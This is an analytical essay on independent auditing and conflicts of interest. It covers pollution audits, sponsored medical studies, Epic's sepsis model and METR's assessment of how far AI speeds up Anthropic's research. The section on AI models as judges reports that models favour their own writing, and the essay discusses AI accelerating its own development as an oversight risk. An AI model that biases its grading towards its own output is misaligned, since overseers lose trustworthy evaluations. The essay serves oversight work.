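These examples assume that control affects verdicts. The strongest evidence that it does comes from an experiment on pollution audits. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. The auditors measure pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator, which can fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

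Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

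Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range.

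Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. Pollution varies from day to day, so a recheck a week or two later won't exactly match even an honest reading. But that variation would produce errors in both directions and wouldn't make the auditors' readings bunch just below the limit.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often when the plant hadn't chosen them, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong. The worst polluters made most of the reductions,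 which were clear for water pollution but not for air.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would be less effective if plants could keep hiring the most lenient firm. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

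The old system already had safeguards that people often recommend for AI auditors, but they weren't enough on their own. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, with plants paying a fixed price. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also require random selection, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, so plants would no longer choose their auditors. But the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits, and a government officer's report overrides an auditor's if the two disagree.

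### Sponsored studies of drugs and devices

In medicine, the company that makes a product often pays for the research on it. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

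Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. The reviewers found no difference between the two groups of studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks for bias miss whatever favours the sponsor.

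A technically excellent trial can still favor a new drug by comparing it with a weak alternative or testing it on something it is likely to pass. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for transparency in medical research, says the reviewers listed how questions are framed and selective reporting among the ways sponsors influence results. Checking only one published study can't reveal another that the company never published.

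In sponsored studies, the conclusions were also less likely to agree with the results. Someone who reads only the summary of a vendor's study could therefore get a more favourable impression than its data support.

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Companies may pay for trials of products they already have good reason to expect will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. The figure for harmful side effects is too uncertain to show a difference either way.

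### Auditors who believe their own verdicts

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption, such as an auditor inventing a pollution reading, is probably the exception. People who want to reach a conclusion notice evidence for it and look harder for flaws in evidence against it, without realising they are doing so. Professionals do this too, and may sincerely deny that their interests affect them.

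Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe how a small concession could grow. One year an auditor accepts an accounting practice that is barely permissible. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the third year the auditor approves a clear breach of the rules, and by the fourth both sides are hiding it. Similarly, an evaluator could accept a weak comparison in its first report on a developer and then have to defend it in the second. This sequence is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that evidence on how the hiring and firing of auditors affects real audits is only indirect.

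Four years later, three of the same researchers reported a direct test in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). They gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the largest US firms. They told half the auditors that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

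A single line about who had hired them seems to have affected the auditors' judgement, even though the cases were hypothetical and no money depended on the answers. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The result is statistically significant (p = 0.037) but not overwhelming, and all the auditors came from one firm at an unusual time.

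Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also tested a possible remedy. They had half the auditors work out their own answer before judging the company's, because people may find it easier to approve somebody else's biased figure than to propose one themselves. This made no significant difference. Asking an evaluator to form its own view before seeing the developer's may therefore not be enough to prevent bias.

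In two further experiments, the researchers paid non-professionals to argue for the buyer or seller of a company and then privately give an impartial estimate of its value. In one, participants could earn a bonus if their private estimate was close to that of an expert panel. Their estimates still leaned toward the side they had represented. The researchers infer that participants had come to believe their own arguments, since otherwise they could have adjusted their estimates and earned more.

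The two kinds of bias call for different responses. A fine for lying may deter an auditor who is inventing numbers, but it has little effect on one who believes the numbers are right. Rechecks can detect both kinds because they measure how much two assessors' findings differ, whatever the reason.

### Epic's sepsis alert

A company and an outside assessor can honestly reach different results, as a dispute over a medical AI product shows. Epic, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

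In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

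One of the researchers nevertheless said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases of sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. They also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis began.

The timing determines who gets credit for noticing the illness. The first version of the model counted a prescription for antibiotics as a warning sign. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at nine o'clock and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises at a quarter past, and the patient meets the formal definition at noon. The model gave almost three hours' warning before the patient met the definition, but the doctor had suspected sepsis fifteen minutes before the score rose. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after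 a clinician had intervened, because an alert at that point gives the clinician no new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems:

| Version and test | Who ran it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
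| First version, fact sheet | Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| First version, one health system, 2021 | University of Michigan | 0.63 |
| First version, four health systems | Wong and colleagues | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Second version, three sites | Epic | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Second version, four health systems | Wong and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The outside test of the second version largely confirmed Epic's figures. This favourable result is more convincing because Andrew Wong had also worked on the critical 2021 study. Part of the agreement probably comes from a shared definition of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that Wong and colleagues also used. Hospitals can also now train the model on their own patients, and all four health systems did.

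A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At the setting that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged developed sepsis. The AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86 when Wong and colleagues assessed every individual score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, instead of giving each hospital visit one result, so a company could truthfully advertise either this range or the higher one.

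Epic also influenced the outside test without running it. The company recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't yet available. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they left out patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. The rule excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. It may be medically sensible, but a hospital needs to count those patients to know how many of its sepsis cases the model detects.

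Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined 22 outside studies of several Epic prediction tools and found average scores consistently lower than Epic's own, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The sepsis model scored 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its older models, and cited the test by Wong and colleagues. That reply is fair for the sepsis model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using its first version in August 2025.

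These studies mostly measure the model's accuracy, not whether doctors treat patients better with it. Wong and colleagues came closest by comparing the model with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood test. In the cases it caught, the second version was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of that sign. But staff were receiving its alerts, so some may have ordered the test because of an alert. To find out whether the alert helps, a hospital would have to show it for some patients and not others, then compare how soon each group got treatment and how many survived.

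### When an AI model is the judge

Developers and auditors increasingly use AI models to grade work, including work that people did with AI. A model has no financial stake, but it can still be biased towards its own writing. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models rated their own output above better human work.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), one explanation for why models favor their own writing is that a model's score for a text depends partly on how predictable the text is to that model, and its own writing is highly predictable to it. But a model might also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Jinming Yang and colleagues therefore built pairs of answers of equal quality, so that any consistent preference had to be bias.

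In a test of 20 models as judges, the more capable ones did not show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Replacing the judge with a newer model from the same developer is therefore not a reliable solution. Having the models score answers on several separate criteria reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

Self-preference could seriously distort an assessment of human-AI work. Suppose caseworkers write some letters alone and others with an assistant, and the two sets are equally good. A fair judge would pick the assisted letter in half of all pairs. If the assistant's own model is the judge and picks it in 60%, the office will think the assistant improves its letters. Reducing that ten-point bias by 31.5% would still leave the figure at about 57%. The judge might also mark down a letter because the caseworker had carefully rewritten the assistant's draft and it no longer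 sounded like the model.

A model from another developer is a better choice but may share some of the bias. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and a judge can favour a model trained on the judge's own output or on a related model's output. Tech Times calls this "preference leakage". Since most developers don't disclose their training data, an outsider may not know which models are related.

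Before relying on a judge, an auditor can test it for bias by giving it pairs that human experts consider equally good, with the order shuffled. If the judge picks the AI-assisted version much more than half the time, the auditor should use another judge or have people do the grading.

### Testing the remedies

**Pooled funding.** Several remedies would take some control away from the assessed company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund. The leading AI companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

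The Gujarat experiment supports taking both payment and selection away from the company. But it combined these changes with random rechecks and, later, pay for accuracy, neither of which is in Koivula and Tlaie's plan. The plan does include rotation, but so did Gujarat's old system. The fund also couldn't stop an assessor from hoping for a job at the company, and Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that staff who used to work for AI companies may still own shares in them. The plan mainly addresses severe risks from AI models. A fund for assessing human-AI work would also need employers to take part, since they control the staff and the results.

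**Random assignment** would stop a company from asking several assessors and publishing the most favourable verdict. In the earlier example, it would bring the value of an honest approval back up from 67% to 82%. It works best when many assessors can do the job. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment, all certified to do the same measurements. OpenAI's four embedded assessors have different specialities, so a random draw might give a question about training to a group that specialises in something else. Timing caseworkers is a more common skill, so a fund could choose among many universities and research firms.

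**Rechecks** have the best support, though the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other measures. They don't need to cover everything. If someone repeats a random fifth of an auditor's readings, an auditor who submits ten false ones has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In an AI study, a second team could regrade a fifth of the letters, or recalculate time savings from the original logs. This works only if the first team keeps the raw material and doesn't know in advance which parts the second team will choose.

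If preregistration required the developer in the first example to name its main measure beforehand, its expected headline result would fall from +11.6 points to zero. Preregistration does not prevent a poor question or an easy comparison, because a company can register those too. It also doesn't help much if the company can withhold the results. A public register should therefore list every study a company starts, with a deadline for publishing the results.

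Disclosing an assessor's conflict of interest helps readers interpret the verdict but doesn't improve it. In the Bayes example, a reader who learns that an approving assessor was conflicted should lower their estimate of the chance that the system is good from 82% to 54%. The reader is less likely to be misled but still doesn't know whether the system works. AEF-1's disclosure rules for AI evaluators have the same limit.

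Disclosure can also replace a stronger rule. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed banning auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. After heavy lobbying by accounting firms, the commission settled for making companies disclose how much they paid for those services. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues note that the disclosure requirement didn't prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Disclosure rules need enforcing too, and TranspariMED reports that medical journals often don't enforce theirs.

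### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment shows that the same auditors can report different results when a company no longer chooses and pays them. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI. The factory auditors could easily invent readings, and companies had strong reasons to want them to, because the regulator could shut a plant down. An AI evaluator with a public reputation may be less willing to make up data, and a company rarely closes because of a poor productivity result.

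Pollution is also easier to recheck than human-AI collaboration. Two teams can sample the same chimney with the same equipment ten days apart and compare their results with the legal limit. In an office that uses AI, caseworkers get better with practice, developers update their models, and people disagree about what a good letter is, so a second study of the same office could reach a different answer even if both teams were honest. Rechecking stored work is easier than repeating the study, but it can't reveal that the developer chose unusually simple applications.

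Drug trials are a closer match for developers' studies, because the sponsor usually influences the design and the decision to publish. But Cochrane's figures describe how often studies favour a product, so a reader can't correct a developer's claimed time saving by dividing it by 1.27. Bias could be worse in AI studies, because a developer can publish a productivity estimate without anyone's approval, whereas drug companies have to satisfy regulators before they can sell a product. But an employer can try an AI product for a month and measure the results itself, which a patient can't easily do with a drug.

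Epic's first sepsis alert is the most useful warning for AI, though it is only one product. An auditor who rechecked Epic's calculations using Epic's definition of sepsis might well have confirmed them. The Michigan researchers got a different result because they chose their own definition and excluded alerts that came too late to help. This is a good reason to let auditors define their own measures, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, ideally after consulting the people who depend on the work.

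## Anthropic's AI-assisted research, assessed from inside and outside

Anthropic's researchers use Claude to help build the next version of Claude. During 2026 the staff, the company and METR all estimated how much this speeds up Anthropic's work. Their estimates ranged from less than 2 times to about 12 times. The human-AI system here is a research organisation that produces models, so the pace at which those models improve is a natural measure of its effectiveness. Anthropic's safety policy also treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign, because AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to notice and fix problems.

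### A survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had reached the ceiling on most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

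The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

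METR examined this evidence in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in the spring and published in May. It learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Fifteen had said no and one had not answered, which Anthropic in effect reported as nobody saying yes. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and prepared a second version of its review without this complaint, but it still recommends the original to readers.

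The answer scale was a bigger problem. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who saw a 0.1% chance and people who saw a 49% chance would have chosen the same answer. Even if everyone had chosen it, the survey couldn't have established that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

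Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If staff misread the question equally often in both directions, these conversations would correct the mistakes that made the model look too capable but not the opposite mistakes. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the risk level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR had a further reason for doubt from its own trial of programmers, because people who misjudge how much AI helps them today may also misjudge what it could do with better software.

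METR's separate objection to the argument was that AI can speed up researchers' work dramatically without replacing them completely. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could become much faster without any researcher losing their job.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The most useful part of its review was the statement that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

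### Four figures for one collaboration

Over the following months, attention moved from whether Claude could replace a researcher to how much faster it made the whole organisation. Anthropic announced that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October, staff used emoji to vote in informal polls on the company's Slack. On average, they said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

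Anthropic gave a much lower figure in its August Risk Report. According to Brinsa, the public version reported that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Code merged per contributor per day | 2021 to 2024 |
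| About 12 times | Staff's own sense of how much faster they work | Their work without the model |
| Less than 2 times | AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research | Research without AI's contribution |
| About 2 times | How fast the models improve on well-specified tasks, whatever the cause | March 2024 to October 2025 |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the increase in code might mean for research. The views are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else. If their output of code rises by a factor of M, their total research output rises by

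U = M^β

If they spent half their time coding, U is √8, or about 2.8. METR's example of documents and pull requests used the same kind of calculation.

The answer barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, more code is of little use without more planning and analysis. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding, and would have to code about 23 times as fast to merge eight times as much code. They would put the time saved into other work, and their research output would still rise by about 2.75 times. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would spend more time coding and would need to be only about five times as fast at it, and their output would rise by about 2.9 times.

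Code written with AI may also be longer than it needs to be. In METR's first trial, programmers with data from both conditions added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4 times, and the gain in research output to about 2.1 times. Some of the remaining code may be barely useful, such as a project-diagramming tool that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa's central estimate, after considering these problems, is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

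A research organisation doesn't speed up as much as its researchers do, because it also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough rule proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would speed up research by a factor of only 1.77. To double the pace of research, they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive. An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, although the exponents are only a guess.

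The polls are harder to reconcile with METR's estimate. By the same rule, researchers who were really 12 times as productive would make research almost four times as fast, about double that estimate. Staff may have overestimated their gain, as METR's programmers did, or counted tasks they would never have started without AI. When Anthropic surveyed staff about their output in March, the median answer was four times as much, which would make research about 2.1 times as fast.

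The last two figures in the table are closer than they look. The private version of the August report, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both "not yet 2" and "roughly 2" accurately describe 1.97, but they leave readers with different impressions, and METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

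The two figures also cover different causes. METR's estimate includes everything that made Anthropic's models improve faster, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast even if AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

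### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November estimate was based on a much closer examination than its spring review. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

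Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling its access to Anthropic's information "unprecedented". This information included figures on different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Its assessment relied on Anthropic's records and what staff told it.

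The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and since October 2025. Its main estimate was that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Scores for unreleased models were especially useful for telling a lasting speedup from a one-off jump. Suppose scores normally rise by one point a month, and then a model appears four months after the last one with a score eight points higher. Progress may have doubled in speed, or the company may have had a single lucky breakthrough worth four points. Another eight-point gain over the next four months would make a lasting change more likely, while a gain of only four would mean the jump was probably a one-off. An outsider has to wait for the next release,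 but METR could look at models that Anthropic already had. Brinsa reports that these models made a lasting change look more plausible. METR could date the unreleased models by when most of Anthropic's employees gained access to them.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way the index turns benchmark results into points. Benchmarks don't directly measure how much harder one task is than another, so whoever builds the index has to assume how difficulty is spread across tasks. If a benchmark has many tasks of nearly the same difficulty, for example, a slightly better model may suddenly solve most of them, and a naive score would exaggerate the improvement. When METR tried other reasonable assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

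The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same figure. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, making later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its rivals' scores would be the misleading ones. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the later increase. Newer models score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

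Most of the METR team concluded that "about twice" was the most likely answer, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer. In November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing which experiment to run next is closer to designing an evaluation than to solving a coding problem.

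### How much of it was AI

METR's 80% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. To measure AI's share, Anthropic would have had to make some researchers work without Claude and compare the results. METR instead considered what else could have sped up progress. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it considered AI the main cause.

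Interviewees gave more than one explanation for the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

Staff numbers could help separate these explanations, but even good data wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose Anthropic had hired many more researchers while adopting better models. The new researchers would run more experiments, and AI would help each of them run even more. Part of the increase would depend on both the hiring and the AI, so there would be no single correct way to divide that part between them.

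The assessment is more definite that, for now, people direct the research and AI helps them carry it out. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. This part of the finding depends on what staff told METR about their own work.

The result seems to have gone against the assessors' expectations. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who expect a small effect and report a large one are less likely to have seen what they wanted to see. Anthropic's own published estimates had also risen, from at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 times in a later document on another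 model.

### What Anthropic removed

METR opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by stating that it could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

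The public therefore has the benchmark trend, with its range of 1.1 to 2.9, but little of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about 2. Someone who distrusts the index can't check whether the other evidence was stronger. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also pointed out that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

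The terms under which METR worked had improved over the year, at least on paper:

| METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February Risk Report | Could redact it or veto publication | No redactions |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Could review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October | Could redact it or veto publication | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
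| Assessment of research speed, November | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR (2026) described the September arrangement in a note on independence at the top of its summary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the October review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. By November Anthropic had given up its veto, but METR had seen far more that the company wanted to keep secret. An evaluator with little access may have nothing worth redacting, so a report without redactions isn't necessarily more open than one with them.

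Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before the assessment, had explained that some information about the company's safety work, including details of training and computing power, could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution was to let evaluators see such information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

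Anthropic's explanation is plausible. An estimate of how much a training technique had helped, or a list of the bottlenecks Anthropic expected, could tell a competitor where to spend its money. If the competitor then moved faster, AI development could also become more dangerous. But outsiders can't tell whether each redaction hid information useful to competitors or facts that would embarrass Anthropic.

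Anthropic could let a second qualified team read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and state whether it agreed with METR. The company says it also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. A second review would be similar to the rechecks in Gujarat, except that Anthropic would still choose who did it. Congress could go further and subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested in a proposal that Mowshowitz repeats.

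### An abandoned check and a job offer

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The cancellation therefore isn't evidence that the answer would have been bad. The check could have shown whether safety research was receiving a similar share of the benefit, which matters a great deal if AI is making the rest of the research faster. It wouldn't have changed the estimate of how fast the models were improving.

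The member of METR's team who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment received an offer and declined it. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work, a safeguard that goes beyond AEF-1's checklist question about current employment. The reviewer could catch a biased calculation but would be less likely to notice a question the person hadn't asked in an interview. On a team this small, one person can considerably influence what the others see.

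METR also acknowledged a more general conflict of interest, since criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. It criticised Anthropic's redactions anyway, and opened the report with its statement about the missing evidence. This is some reassurance that METR is willing to annoy Anthropic, though readers can't know what it would have written if future access hadn't been at stake.

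### An interest in both directions

A company that sells an AI product usually wants the product's effects to look large, and Anthropic has more reason than most. Claude is a tool for programmers and researchers, so a report that it doubles the pace of Anthropic's research is good advertising. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well pay more for a company whose product helps it improve that product. It had completed the sale by the time Newsroom America reported on METR's tests on 20 November.

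But a high figure can also take Anthropic over a threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which it commits to safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two conditions hold:

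- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly the result of AI automating that research, not of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold's wording can be read in two ways. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold, because METR's estimates imply a factor of about 1.8. If progress only has to double for reasons that are plausibly mostly AI, Anthropic may have reached it. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. The fastest sustained rate within an earlier period could be higher than that period's average, and using it as the baseline would make the acceleration look smaller.

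Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

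These statements fit the incentives behind the documents they appeared in. The February survey and the public August report, which had to establish that the risks were low, tended to give low figures. The eightfold increase in code appeared in a blog post about AI that improves itself, where a large number strengthens the point. In a share filing, a company has legal reasons not to play down a risk, and this risk also sounds impressive. This doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic chose a number to suit an audience. The private August estimate of just under 2 is consistent with the public claim, and Anthropic let METR see it.

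Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration is hard to interpret because the reader doesn't know which way to adjust it. A customer can reasonably treat a vendor's claim about time savings as an upper limit, since the vendor has little reason to be modest, and a regulator can treat a factory's pollution figures as a lower limit. Even Anthropic's call for slower AI development gives it a reason to publish high figures, because faster acceleration makes the case for slowing down more urgent.

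AP (2026) simplified METR's finding further, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary of the main conclusion, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and readers could easily take it to mean that Anthropic's researchers get twice as much done.

### Measures that others could check

Eight months before METR's assessment, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed a set of measures for tracking this kind of collaboration. They argued that no single measure would be reliable, but that several together could compensate for one another's weaknesses. Some of their measures would help to answer questions that METR's assessment leaves open:

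| Question | Measures | Who could start |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI or hiring cause the acceleration? | Number of researchers, and the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of staff | The company, while outsiders estimate staff numbers from public sources |
| How much faster are staff with AI? | Records of how researchers spend their time, and randomised trials with and without AI | The company, with surveys and time-tracking software that outsiders design |
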